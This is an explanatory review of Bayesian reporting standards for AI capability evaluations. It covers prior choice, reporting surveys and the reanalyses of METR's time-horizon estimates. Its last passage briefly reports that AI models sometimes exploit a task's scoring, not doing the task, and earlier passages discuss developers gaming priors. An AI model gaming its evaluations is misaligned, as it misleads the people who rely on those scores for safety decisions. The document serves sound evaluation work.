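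### When the prior comes from an older model

Evaluators can also build a prior from earlier results. Kruschke describes updating a very broad prior with a small set of representative data and using the posterior as the new prior. For example, if an older AI model failed the task in all eight attempts, a uniform prior becomes Beta(1, 9). Luettgau and colleagues imagine future systems that store the posterior from one evaluation as the prior for the next.

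Zhao and colleagues show how much the required testing depends on the assessor's confidence that a new version is at least as safe as the old one. Suppose an earlier version of a car has driven the 69 million miles needed in their example. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, it needs no further testing. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million miles of its own, and at 80% about 170 million, more than the old version needed. Even a small doubt adds this much testing because the old version's good record no longer rules out a less safe new one.

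A prior based on an older version is harder to justify for dangerous capabilities than for car safety, because developers train new models to be more capable than old ones. An evaluator could rarely be 99% confident that a new model is no better at a dangerous task than its predecessor. Eight failures by the older model are therefore a poor reason to use Beta(1, 9) as the prior for the new one.

### Who should choose

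A developer that wants to release a model benefits from a low estimate of its dangerous abilities. An analysis plan stops the developer from changing the prior after seeing the results, but the developer could still write Beta(1, 9) into the plan and schedule 20 attempts. So it matters who chooses the prior, as well as when they choose it.

A default prior leaves the least room for tuning because everyone uses the same one. Readers also learn how it behaves, and results from different developers are comparable. Van Doorn and colleagues accept defaults when prior knowledge is absent, vague or hard to obtain, and say that analysts need more justification the further they move from them. Kruschke agrees that defaults limit arbitrary choices but cautions that they may not represent what people know. For pass/fail data, the uniform prior and Beta(½, ½) are both plausible defaults, so a standard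 would have to name one.

Experts can supply knowledge that a default prior ignores, which is most valuable when each attempt is expensive. An evaluator might ask several specialists how likely the model is to succeed less than 1%, 10% and 50% of the time, fit a distribution to each person's answers and average the distributions. Updating this average on the data gives more weight to the experts who predicted the results better. Suppose one expert's answers give Beta(1, 9) and another's give Beta(2, 8). After 20 failures in 20 attempts, the combined probability that the success rate is below 10% is 91.9%. This is higher than 87.7%, the midpoint of the two experts' updated probabilities, because the first expert's distribution made a run of failures more likely. Independent experts can be hard to find because the people who know a new model best often work for its developer, and the developer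 may also decide whom to ask.

If a developer gains from a low estimate, an evaluator can use a sceptical prior, which starts from a higher estimate and requires data to lower it. Starting from Beta(2, 8), the evaluator needs 37 straight failures, nine more than with the uniform prior, and the extra attempts cost $1,800. More safe models also fail the evaluation. Which prior counts as sceptical depends on the claim, because a developer advertising the same ability to customers would gain from a high estimate. A reviewer could also choose a prior so pessimistic that no affordable evaluation would overcome it.

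An evaluator can avoid choosing a single prior by reporting how well the claim is supported under each of several priors, so that readers can use the one closest to their own view. This suits a scientific paper better than a release decision, which requires a yes or no. A range of priors can also mislead if the developer sets its limits, because a claim can hold under three optimistic priors without being robust.

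For a safety claim, it is probably best to combine these approaches. The plan could name a default prior for the main analysis, let a reviewer with no stake in the release add a sceptical one, and require the claim to pass under both. The developer could add an informed prior and argue for it, but the claim could not pass under that prior alone. With the uniform prior and Beta(2, 8), 20 failures would support the claim under neither prior, 28 under the uniform prior only, and 37 under both.

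### What to publish

The report should give the probability of the claim and a credible interval under every prior in the range. For the running example, these results fit in one short table.

The report should also give the tipping point in terms that a reader can judge. For example, it can say that, among priors of the form Beta(1, b), the claim passes only for those that already gave more than a 59% chance of a success rate below 10%. Most people will find this clearer than "the claim passes if b exceeds 8.4". In a hierarchical analysis, the evaluator can refit the model with wider and narrower priors on the spread of success rates across domains, find where the verdict changes, and translate that point into a range of success rates.

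Finally, the report should state who proposed each prior in the range, when and on what evidence, and which plausible priors they left out. If the evaluator also releases the posterior draws and the formula for the original prior, a reader who disagrees with that prior can test another that is reasonably similar to it by weighting each draw by the new prior density divided by the original.

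## Whether published analyses follow the guidelines

BARG recommends that authors show their results under several priors, but most published Bayesian analyses have not done so, and many have not even stated the prior they used. When Kruschke wrote BARG, he collected five surveys of published articles, mainly from medicine and the behavioural sciences. The surveys predate current AI evaluations, but they show what authors tend to leave out of their reports.

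### Surveys from other fields

The table shows the share of articles that reported each item. A dash means Kruschke gives no figure. Mixed-treatment comparisons combine many trials to compare several treatments, and N-of-1 studies each follow a single patient.

| Survey | Articles | Prior | Convergence | Prior sensitivity analysis | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 17 | 24% | – | 18% | – |
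| Mixed-treatment comparisons | 34 | 53% | 35% | 12% | 21% |
| Applied Bayesian analyses | 99 | 44% | 43% | 12% | – |
| Epidemiology | 70 | 53% | – | 6% | – |
| Meta-analyses of N-of-1 studies | 11 | – | 27% | – | 18% |

Authors omitted sensitivity analyses more often than any other item. In the largest survey, 87.9% of the 99 articles had none, 55.6% left out the prior's settings and 56.6% did not report checking for convergence. Of 70 epidemiology articles, 66 had no sensitivity analysis. Across the four surveys with a figure for sensitivity analyses, about 23 of 220 articles (roughly 10%) reported one, assuming no article appears in two surveys.

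The extra work of a sensitivity analysis may explain why authors skip it, but not why they omit priors, which usually take a line each to state. Of the 70 epidemiology articles, 33 did not specify the prior, while only 2 failed to specify a statistical model and 14 failed to name the software. Omitting the prior can leave a result uninterpretable. In the running example, 20 failures give a probability from 80.1% to 96.1% that the success rate is below 10%, depending on which of four ordinary priors the evaluator chose.

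The N-of-1 survey found much higher compliance with its checklist, ROBUST, the seven-item list from 2005. Of the 11 articles reviewed, five got full marks and the other six missed one item, usually the sensitivity analysis. But only three of the 11 mentioned convergence diagnostics, two shared their code and none mentioned effective sample size. ROBUST has no items on any of these, so an article could get full marks and still give readers no way to judge the computation.

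Some of the samples are very small. With a uniform prior, finding sensitivity analyses in 3 of 17 articles gives a 95% credible interval of about 6% to 41% for the underlying rate. The reviewers also used different criteria and could see only published material, so some authors may have checked convergence without reporting it. Even so, the surveys with usable figures all found that fewer than one article in five included a sensitivity analysis, which is hard to attribute to chance or to one strict reviewer.

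### Whether guidelines change what authors report

All five surveys predate BARG, so they can't show whether it has helped. Kruschke's evidence for guidelines in general comes from a survey of editors and authors about TREND, a reporting guideline for evaluations without random assignment. Most of the editors thought every author and reviewer should use reporting guidelines, and the authors said they would be more inclined to use them if their peers did. These answers are evidence that people approve of guidelines, but they don't measure any change in what people publish. The survey recommended research to demonstrate that guidelines work, and Kruschke claims only that using BARG "may improve" reporting.

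Comparing analyses published before and after BARG would be better evidence, but it could easily mislead. Kallioinen and colleagues proposed power-scaling, a test of prior sensitivity that takes little computation, in 2021, the same year that BARG appeared. If more authors have reported sensitivity analyses since then, BARG might be the reason, or the analysis might have become easier. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing journals that require BARG with similar journals that do not, over the same years.

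Researchers would also need more articles than any of the five surveys had. Suppose that 12% of articles included a sensitivity analysis before a journal adopted BARG, and that adoption doubled this to 24%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 160 articles from before adoption and 160 from after.

### How AI papers check their graders

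A survey of AI research provides evidence on the accuracy of the grader, an item that BARG lacks. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) reviewed 67 papers published between 2020 and 2026 in the ACL Anthology, a library of research on language processing. The papers evaluate methods for estimating how confident a language model should be in its answers, so researchers first have to decide which answers are correct.

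Of the 67 papers, 61 used an automated grader, and only 14 of those checked it against human judgements. In seven papers, Ilia and Aziz could not identify the grader. Most of these papers probably do not report a posterior, but unchecked grades cause the same problem in a Bayesian analysis, because the model has no term for grading error unless the analyst adds one.

Ilia and Aziz also measured how much a poor grader can distort results. They ranked seven confidence measures on three sets of 100 questions, using human judgements and then a range of automated graders. With the worst graders, the measure that ranked first under human judgements often dropped to between fourth and sixth. Mediocre measures fell less, so a bad grader can hide the difference that the evaluation was meant to find.

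They fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model that estimates how often each grader recognizes correct answers and how often it recognizes wrong ones. They summarized each grader's performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of correct answers it accepts with the share of accepted answers that are correct. The main text shows 50% and 95% highest-density intervals for some of the graders, on one language model's answers to one set of questions, and an appendix gives the distributions for all of them. This is good practice by the standard of BARG's third step. But they sorted the graders into good, medium and bad using a single estimate of each grader's F1, with cutoffs at 0.7 and 0.3. A grader with an estimate of 0.71 counts as good even if its interval extends well below 0.7. They could have reported the probability that each grader's F1 exceeds 0.7, which their model already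 provides.

### Two AI papers with different gaps

Two recent papers illustrate how unevenly AI researchers cover BARG's six steps. They were hand-picked, so they don't show how common each practice is.

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers to ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. They asked a language model to edit a correct program for each puzzle until the program produced the same wrong answer as a person or an AI model. They then used hierarchical Bayesian regressions to test, among other things, whether the edited programs were simpler than the originals.

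*In-Context Learning for Diagram Code Generation* compares three ways of prompting o3 and GPT-4o to turn 25 texts into diagrams. One prompt has no example, one has an example text paired with a diagram, and one has an example analysis of a text's structure paired with a diagram. The researchers graded the 150 diagrams by hand and fitted a separate model to each of three outcomes.

| BARG step | LeGris and colleagues | *In-Context Learning for Diagram Code Generation* |
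|---|---|---|
| 1. Statistical model | Formulas for the likelihoods and nearly all priors; one prior is a software default | Formulas for the likelihoods and both sets of priors |
| 2. Computation | Software versions and limits for R-hat, ESS and divergences, but no measured values | Worst R-hat, lowest bulk ESS and divergences for every fit, but no software version |
| 3. Posterior | 94% highest-density intervals; no posterior predictive check in the statistical methods | Posterior predictive plots; the table of estimates doesn't give the type or probability of the intervals |
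| 4. Decisions | Treats an interval that includes zero as inconclusive; no smallest difference that matters | The same |
| 5. Sensitivity | None in the statistical methods | Every estimate under two priors |
| 6. Reproducibility | Public code; data promised on publication | Public code and data |

Both papers report far more than most of the articles in Kruschke's surveys, but neither would satisfy a strict reviewer. Each also has at least one strength where the other is weak. LeGris and colleagues specify their intervals exactly, so a reader who prefers 95% intervals knows to widen them by about 4%. They also disclose that an earlier version of one model failed to converge and explain what replaced it. They say they will give the warm-up length for each model, but the model descriptions omit it.

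The diagram study reports two divergences in one fit, which the researchers fixed by making the sampler take smaller steps. For the six fits to human grades, the lowest bulk ESS ranges from 684 to 1,015. But the diagnostics table omits tail ESS, even though some conclusions depend on exactly where an interval ends.

### What the second prior revealed

The diagram study's sensitivity analysis changed its conclusions. The first prior on each effect was a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds. The second was a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 1, which favours effects close to zero but also allows very large ones. The study estimated nine effects on the human grades. Under the normal prior, five had intervals that excluded zero:

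| Effect | Interval under the normal prior | Interval under the Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|
| Structure example on departures from the source text | −2.23 to −0.42 | −2.10 to −0.26 |
| Text example on departures from the source text | −1.90 to −0.15 | −1.76 to 0.04 |
| o3 instead of GPT-4o on departures from the source text | −1.55 to −0.07 | −1.40 to 0.00 |
| Structure example on factual errors | −3.35 to −0.06 | −3.06 to 0.03 |
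| o3 instead of GPT-4o on overall quality | 0.64 to 2.27 | 0.52 to 2.16 |

Only the intervals in the first and last rows clearly exclude zero under both priors. With the normal prior alone, the researchers could have reported five findings instead of two. They present the first effect as their main result, a reduction of nearly 70% in the odds that a diagram departs from its source text. They describe the evidence for the middle three effects as uncertain.

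The evidence changed much less than the verdicts. If the posteriors are roughly normal, the probability that o3 departs from the source text less often than GPT-4o is about 98% under the first prior and 97% under the second. If the ESS at the upper end of the interval were 1,000, the upper limit of 0.00 would have a Monte Carlo standard error of about 0.03, so a rerun could easily put it on either side of zero. Reporting the probabilities would be more useful than sorting effects by whether their intervals cross zero.

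The prior mattered less in the second part of the study, where an automated grader scored 600 diagrams. The estimated effect of the structure example on scores below the maximum was 0.53 under one prior and 0.52 under the other.

Publishing every estimate also lets readers catch a mistake they could not have found from the text alone. According to the text, GPT-4.1 was the baseline for comparing AI models in this second part, but the tables list an effect for GPT-4.1 and none for GPT-4.1-mini, which suggests that GPT-4.1-mini was the real baseline. Either the sentence or a label is wrong.

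### What a predictive check would have revealed

LeGris and colleagues found that programs matching human errors on one set of puzzles were on average 19.1% shorter than the originals. Some of this shortening comes from the editing procedure, which deletes lines that no longer affect the answer. To measure this effect, they ran the same procedure on correct answers and got programs that were 5.2% shorter. The difference is 13.9 percentage points, with a 94% interval from 11.6 to 16.4.

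The procedure can shorten a program but never lengthen it, so the change in length must lie between −100% and 0%. However, the statistical model's prior for the average change in the control programs is a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 150 percentage points, which puts about three-quarters of its probability on impossible values. A prior predictive check would have shown this.

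With thousands of programs in the data, the prior hardly affects the result. The normal likelihood is a bigger concern because it also allows impossible values, and some appear in the results. For errors about where a region begins or ends, the model estimates that programs are 2.0% longer than the originals, with an interval from 3.0% shorter to 7.3% longer. A posterior predictive check would have shown many simulated programs longer than their originals, although none of the real ones were.

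This probably makes little difference to the main comparison, where the gap and the sample are both large, but it casts doubt on the estimates for individual kinds of error, several of which are close to zero. LeGris and colleagues describe their model well enough for an outsider to spot the problem, which is one of the main reasons to publish formulas.

### Posteriors in official reports

AISI's HiBayES paper, a government example, meets much of BARG's first step, on the statistical model, and part of the second and third, on computation and the posterior. It gives explicit decision rules for the fourth step but falls short on the fifth because its worked examples don't vary the priors. The software helps with the sixth step, reproducibility, but an outsider would also need the table of GAIA attempts to rerun the GAIA analysis.

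Google's LearnLM report is an example from a developer, and it covers BARG's preamble by giving its reasons for a Bayesian analysis.

Neither document uses a posterior to decide whether a model is safe to release. The HiBayES paper demonstrates a method, and its danger line is hypothetical. LearnLM compares AI systems for education. Two documents are too few to establish how often system cards, the reports developers publish with new models, contain posterior-based capability claims. To find out, researchers would need to choose a set of system cards and government reports in advance, identify every such claim and score it against all six steps. They should count reports with no posterior-based claims separately, because an ordinary percentage with a confidence interval does not break a Bayesian guideline.

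### Turning advice into automatic tests

Software could do some of the checking if authors forget items or run out of time. *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* examines how much of the usual advice a computer can apply. Three of the researchers read all of *Statistical Rethinking*, a widely used textbook by Richard McElreath, to find the checks it recommends. They left out those that depend on subjective judgement and turned the rest into 17 automatic checks. One simulates data from known parameter values and tests whether the model recovers them.

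They then applied the checks to 59 statistical models written for PyMC, a Python package for Bayesian analysis. Of these, 29 came from the textbook, 26 from a public benchmark collection and 4 from PyMC's website. For each check, at least one model passed and at least one failed.

Random sampling could make such tests unreliable, since the same model might pass one run and fail the next. The researchers ran each of their 123 combinations of model and check 200 times. A test whose result changed in 3% of runs would almost certainly produce both outcomes in 200 runs. Only six of the 123 combinations produced both, and all six involved models from the benchmark collection, which tend to be larger and more complex. An evaluator with a complicated hierarchical model should therefore repeat a test before relying on its result.

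The researchers also used a standard programming tool to make small changes to the models' code, such as replacing a multiplication with a subtraction, to see whether the 17 checks would catch them, as programmers often do to judge software tests. Most of the changes crashed the program before any check could run, and the rest hardly affected the statistical results. This method therefore provides little evidence of how well the checks catch realistic statistical mistakes, such as an unsuitable likelihood.

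The study shows that automatic checking is feasible, but it does not show that analysts do it. The researchers searched for models that suited each check and created faulty versions where they had none, so the 51 failing combinations cannot be used to estimate how often real analyses go wrong.

None of the collection's 17 checks compares results under different priors, which is where published articles are weakest. The nearest check measures how far the data moved the posterior from the prior, but it was the least stable, with its outcome changing for 3 of the 14 models tested. An evaluator who wants an automatic warning about the prior would have to add a separate test, such as power-scaling.

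## What happened when METR's time horizons were reanalysed

METR, a research non-profit, publishes a prominent estimate of AI capability called the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that the *New York Times* compared METR's plot of these horizons with Moore's law, and that the plot helped build support for slowing AI development.

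METR has released its code and results, so both its staff and outsiders have rerun the analysis under other assumptions. Some of them used Bayesian models, though METR's original analysis isn't Bayesian.

### How METR estimates a horizon

The current version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt a task and defines the task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times. If there is no usable human time, someone estimates the length. Each AI model attempts each task several times, and every attempt is a pass or a fail.

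METR fits a curve to each AI model separately:

log-odds of success = β(log h − log t),

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Success at 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR's figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 are a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which imply a slope of about 0.6. With that slope, doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by about a third.

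METR weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. To compute confidence intervals, METR uses a bootstrap that resamples families, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. The intervals are wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR gives a horizon of 320 minutes with a 95% interval from 170 to 729.

Even so, the bootstrap leaves out errors in the task lengths and in the shape of the curve. Every resample uses the same lengths and the same shape, so the interval would be no wider if the lengths were badly wrong.

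### A penalty that acted as a prior

Until 3 March 2026, METR's code did something slightly different from what METR had intended. As METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains, the code maximized

10 × (weighted log-likelihood) − β².

Dividing by 10 doesn't move the maximum, so this is the same as maximizing the weighted log-likelihood minus β²/10. A normal prior on the slope β with mean zero and variance v subtracts β²/(2v) from the log posterior, which matches the β²/10 term when v is 5. According to the printed formula, METR was therefore reporting the peak of a posterior under a normal prior on the slope with mean zero and standard deviation about 2.2.

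A slope of zero would mean that AI models do equally well on short and long tasks, which nobody believes. The prior pulled every slope towards zero and made the curves too flat. Suppose it is clear from the data that an AI model passes 75% of two-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.6, its 50% horizon is 12.5 hours. If the prior lowers the slope to 0.55, the curve falls more slowly and the 50% horizon rises to 14.7 hours, while the 80% horizon drops from 74 minutes to 71.

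Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%. The 50% horizons of older models changed less, but their 80% horizons changed more. METR kept the term in the code for convenience and replaced the 10 with 100,000, which makes the penalty too weak to matter.

The printed formula doesn't fully explain a change of 20%. The prior's standard deviation of 2.2 is wide compared with a slope of 0.6, and with the weights METR describes, the tasks together count as more than 100 independent results. By a rough calculation, the prior would move the horizon of an AI model like Opus 4.6 by a few per cent at most. The code may also have rescaled the weights, for instance so that they added up to 1, which would have given the data much less influence, so readers can't tell how strong the prior was without reading the code.

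### What moves the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6

METR published its sensitivity study on 20 March 2026, after finding one mistake and wondering whether there were others. The study focuses on Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon of any AI model, because few tasks were long enough to show where its success rate drops. The table gives some of the results. Several of the 80% figures, and the 50% figure for the shared slope, are approximate because they were calculated from percentages in the study.

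| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected model | 11h 59m | 1h 10m |
| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a pass | 9h | Over 2h |
| One slope shared by all AI models | 8h 20m | 1h 36m |
| Private tasks only | 7h 11m | 51m |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7h 38m | 1h 16m |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5h 20m | 1h 1m |

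In the second row, changing failures to passes lowers the AI model's 50% horizon by three hours, even though the model now has more successes. A steep logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so the few that happen have a large effect on the fit. They flatten the curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon. Without those failures, the curve can be steep again.

METR tried about ten other curves, including some that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and some with no fixed shape. Across the reasonable curves, the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. The horizons for other models varied less.

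To compare the curves, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted the results on it. The logistic curve with one slope for all AI models did best. Using a prior on the slope had been sensible, but the earlier prior wrongly pulled each slope towards zero instead of towards the slopes' common average. Pulling them towards that average improved the predictions, and a stronger pull improved them more.

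About 15% of the tasks are public, so AI models could have seen them in training. Leaving them out made little difference to most models' 50% horizons, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five long AI research tasks. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorization in simple checks. METR thinks the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon estimate.

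METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length, and that 80% of the estimated lengths are within a factor of 4. When task lengths are noisy, the longest ones are more likely to be overestimates, which inflates the longest horizons. METR estimated the size of this effect by adding more noise to the lengths, measuring how much the horizon grew, and extrapolating back to zero noise. It has little confidence in the exact result, because adding a realistic amount of noise sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

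METR concludes that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of analysis. Its move from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026 supports this. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, and that of a GPT-4 version from late 2023 fell by 57%. Few of the analysis choices change an estimate that much. METR had also changed its testing software, but this explained little of the difference.

For recent AI models, most reasonable alternative analyses lower METR's estimate of the 50% horizon. METR is reassured that the alternatives mostly stay inside its confidence intervals, but an interval can be wide enough to contain them all and still be centred too high.

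### Four growth curves with the same past

In February 2026 Jonas Moss, a statistician at BI Norwegian Business School, published a Bayesian reanalysis titled *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. He used an item response model, the kind examiners use to estimate students' ability and question difficulty together. In his model, difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. METR's curves have no separate term for such differences.

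Moss also modelled how ability grows with an AI model's release date, using four different curve shapes. The dates below are when the 50% horizon reaches one month and 125 years under each shape. Some forecasters associate a 125-year horizon with fully automated coding.

| Growth of ability | One month: mean date (95% credible interval) | 125 years: mean date (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
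| Linear, so the horizon grows exponentially | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 to Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 to Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

All four shapes fit the existing results about equally well, as measured by how well they predict left-out data. Under the linear shape, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, close to METR's own estimate. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the other shapes would probably fit badly if Moss included AI models back to 2019. Moss added the older data, and the scores still barely differed.

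That comparison is weaker than it looks. Moss gives each AI model its own ability, which can sit above or below the trend. If the scores measure predictions of single task results, as seems likely, then an AI model's other results already determine its ability, and the trend has little effect on the predictions. All four shapes would then score about the same, even if one described the trend badly. A better test would leave out all results from the newest AI models and predict them from the older models. Moss may still be right, since there are few AI models to fit a trend to. METR had re-estimated only 14 when it released version 1.1.

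### Priors written by coding assistants

Moss fitted his models in Stan with four chains of 1,000 draws each and posted the code. He let two coding assistants, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, choose all the priors, and thought their choices "appear reasonable enough". The formulas are in the code but not the post. He did no prior sensitivity analysis, reasoning that there was plenty of data. The post doesn't include R-hat or effective sample size.

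This is a thin justification for the priors by BARG's standard, although Moss was unusually frank about where they came from. The argument that there is plenty of data probably holds for the difficulty of tasks, but it doesn't hold for the future trend. When Moss tried a fifth trend shape, in which ability becomes infinite on some date, the posterior for that date hardly moved from the prior. That prior was a coding assistant's guess, so a forecast based on the posterior would have been little more than the same guess.

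There is nothing wrong with asking an assistant to suggest a prior, but Moss could have checked the suggestions cheaply with power-scaling.

### Two meanings of an 80% horizon

Moss also claimed that METR overstates 80% horizons roughly tenfold. He distinguished the "typical" 80% horizon from the "marginal" one. The typical horizon is the task length at which an AI model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a randomly chosen task of that length.

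For example, an AI model might attempt three tasks of the same length but different difficulty. It has an 80% chance of succeeding on the middle one, and the others are 3 units of log-odds easier and harder. Its chances on those are 99% and 17%, so its average over the three is 65%. The hard task lowers the average much more than the easy one raises it. For the average to reach 80%, the tasks have to be shorter. If the model's chance on the middle task is 50%, the two effects cancel and the two definitions agree.

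In Moss's fit, tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times longer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical 80% horizon is 21.1 minutes and the marginal one is 0.8 minutes. METR's original estimate was 15 minutes.

Moss first described METR's figure as roughly a typical time horizon. Kwa replied that it is closer to marginal, because METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task of a given length, including the hard ones. Moss then accepted that he had been wrong to call it typical, but he wasn't convinced it was marginal. If Kwa is right, the two analyses estimated much the same quantity, so the difference in definitions doesn't explain why their results, 15 minutes and 0.8 minutes, differ by a factor of nearly 19.

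### A second Bayesian model, unpublished

Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR and later wrote its March sensitivity study, then commented that he had recently built his own Bayesian version of the time horizon model. He agreed that the marginal definition was right and had used it too. But his 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice METR's, while Moss's were far below METR's.

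After a quick look at Moss's code, Barry could only guess why their results differed. METR's data file records whether people completed each task or somebody estimated its length. Moss had used all the tasks together, so errors in the estimated lengths would look like real differences in difficulty, and his marginal horizons would come out too short. Barry had handled the two groups separately and defined the horizon only for tasks that people had timed. Moss replied that he had taken the data mostly as they were and that this could explain the difference.

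It is a plausible guess, but nobody else could test it because Barry hadn't written up his model. He had designed it to fit into METR's codebase and was still trying to extract a standalone version. His comment did include two plots, which helped catch an error. He had first written that his results were a factor of two lower than METR's, and he corrected the comment after a reader asked whether they were actually higher.

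The model still appears to be unpublished. In the March study, METR listed a fully Bayesian approach among the changes not feasible for that post. Nguyen and Fithian reviewed statistical work on the horizons in October 2026 and cited nothing by Barry except the March study.

### What outsiders did next

Moss had treated human times as exact because he thought METR had released only the average for each task. Tomas Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, pointed out that the individual times were already in METR's repository. Korenblit modelled the errors in them, posted his code, and found that very large errors were more common than under a log-normal distribution. METR's noise adjustment assumes log-normal errors, so the adjusted horizons in the table above may need rechecking.

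Nguyen and Fithian questioned the assumption that task difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Moss had plotted the relationship and found little curvature, and *BRIDGE* (2026), which fits an item response model to several benchmarks, also treats it as linear. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape from the data, using one flexible curve for all 26 AI models in their analysis. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. They estimate that an AI model needs a much smaller gain in ability to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

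METR had also tried flexible curves, but it fitted a separate one to each AI model, and these curves predicted no better than a simple logistic curve. A curve shared across models can be fitted to far more data. Nguyen and Fithian also confirmed that a shared slope predicts better than METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

### Which reporting items would have helped

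| Problem | What could have exposed it earlier |
|---|---|
| The penalty on the slope | A formula for every prior and penalty; a refit with a weaker penalty; a test on simulated data |
| A curve that fits short tasks badly | A plot of predicted and observed success by task length; a log of the curves tried |
| Disagreement over what an 80% horizon means | An estimand written as a formula |
| Estimated task lengths treated as measurements | A description of every field in the data file |
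| Untested priors | A reason for each prior and a sensitivity analysis |
| Barry's unexplained result | Release of his code |
| Dependence on a few long tasks | No item on how to report the analysis; a count of tasks by length would have given a warning |

BARG asks for the formula of every prior, but METR wasn't doing a Bayesian analysis and had no reason to think of its penalty as a prior. A standard for AI evaluations should therefore cover any term that pulls an estimate towards a chosen value, whatever the analyst calls it. Releasing the code did not guarantee that anyone would catch the mistake quickly, because a single constant in a regression call is easy to miss.

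METR could have detected the penalty's effect by simulating results for an invented AI model with a 12-hour horizon and fitting them. If the penalty made horizons 25% too long, as a 20% cut implies, the average estimate over 100 simulated datasets would have shown this clearly, even with intervals that span a factor of two in each direction.

METR had disclosed some of the other problems itself, though readers who saw only a single number on a plot would not have known about them. In a January 2026 note on limitations, one of the original paper's main authors warned that its 80% horizon was a kind of afterthought and that two parameters can't fit both ends of the success curve. When METR announced version 1.1, it stated that people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

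METR acknowledges that it updated its tasks without rigid selection criteria, and so may have slightly changed the quantity it was estimating. No reporting item can determine which tasks belong in the test, but an analysis plan with a written definition of the task population would help more than any description of the statistics.

Because the data were public, Moss, Korenblit, and Nguyen and Fithian did not need to run any AI models. Between them, they tested the trend, the timing errors and the shape of the curve. The critique *How to game the METR plot* used the task list to show that only 14 tasks then fell between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for the leading AI models.

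METR's reviewers look for runs in which an AI model exploited the scoring instead of doing the task, and they change some of the results. Most of the tasks are private, so outsiders who reanalyse the scores have to trust those decisions.
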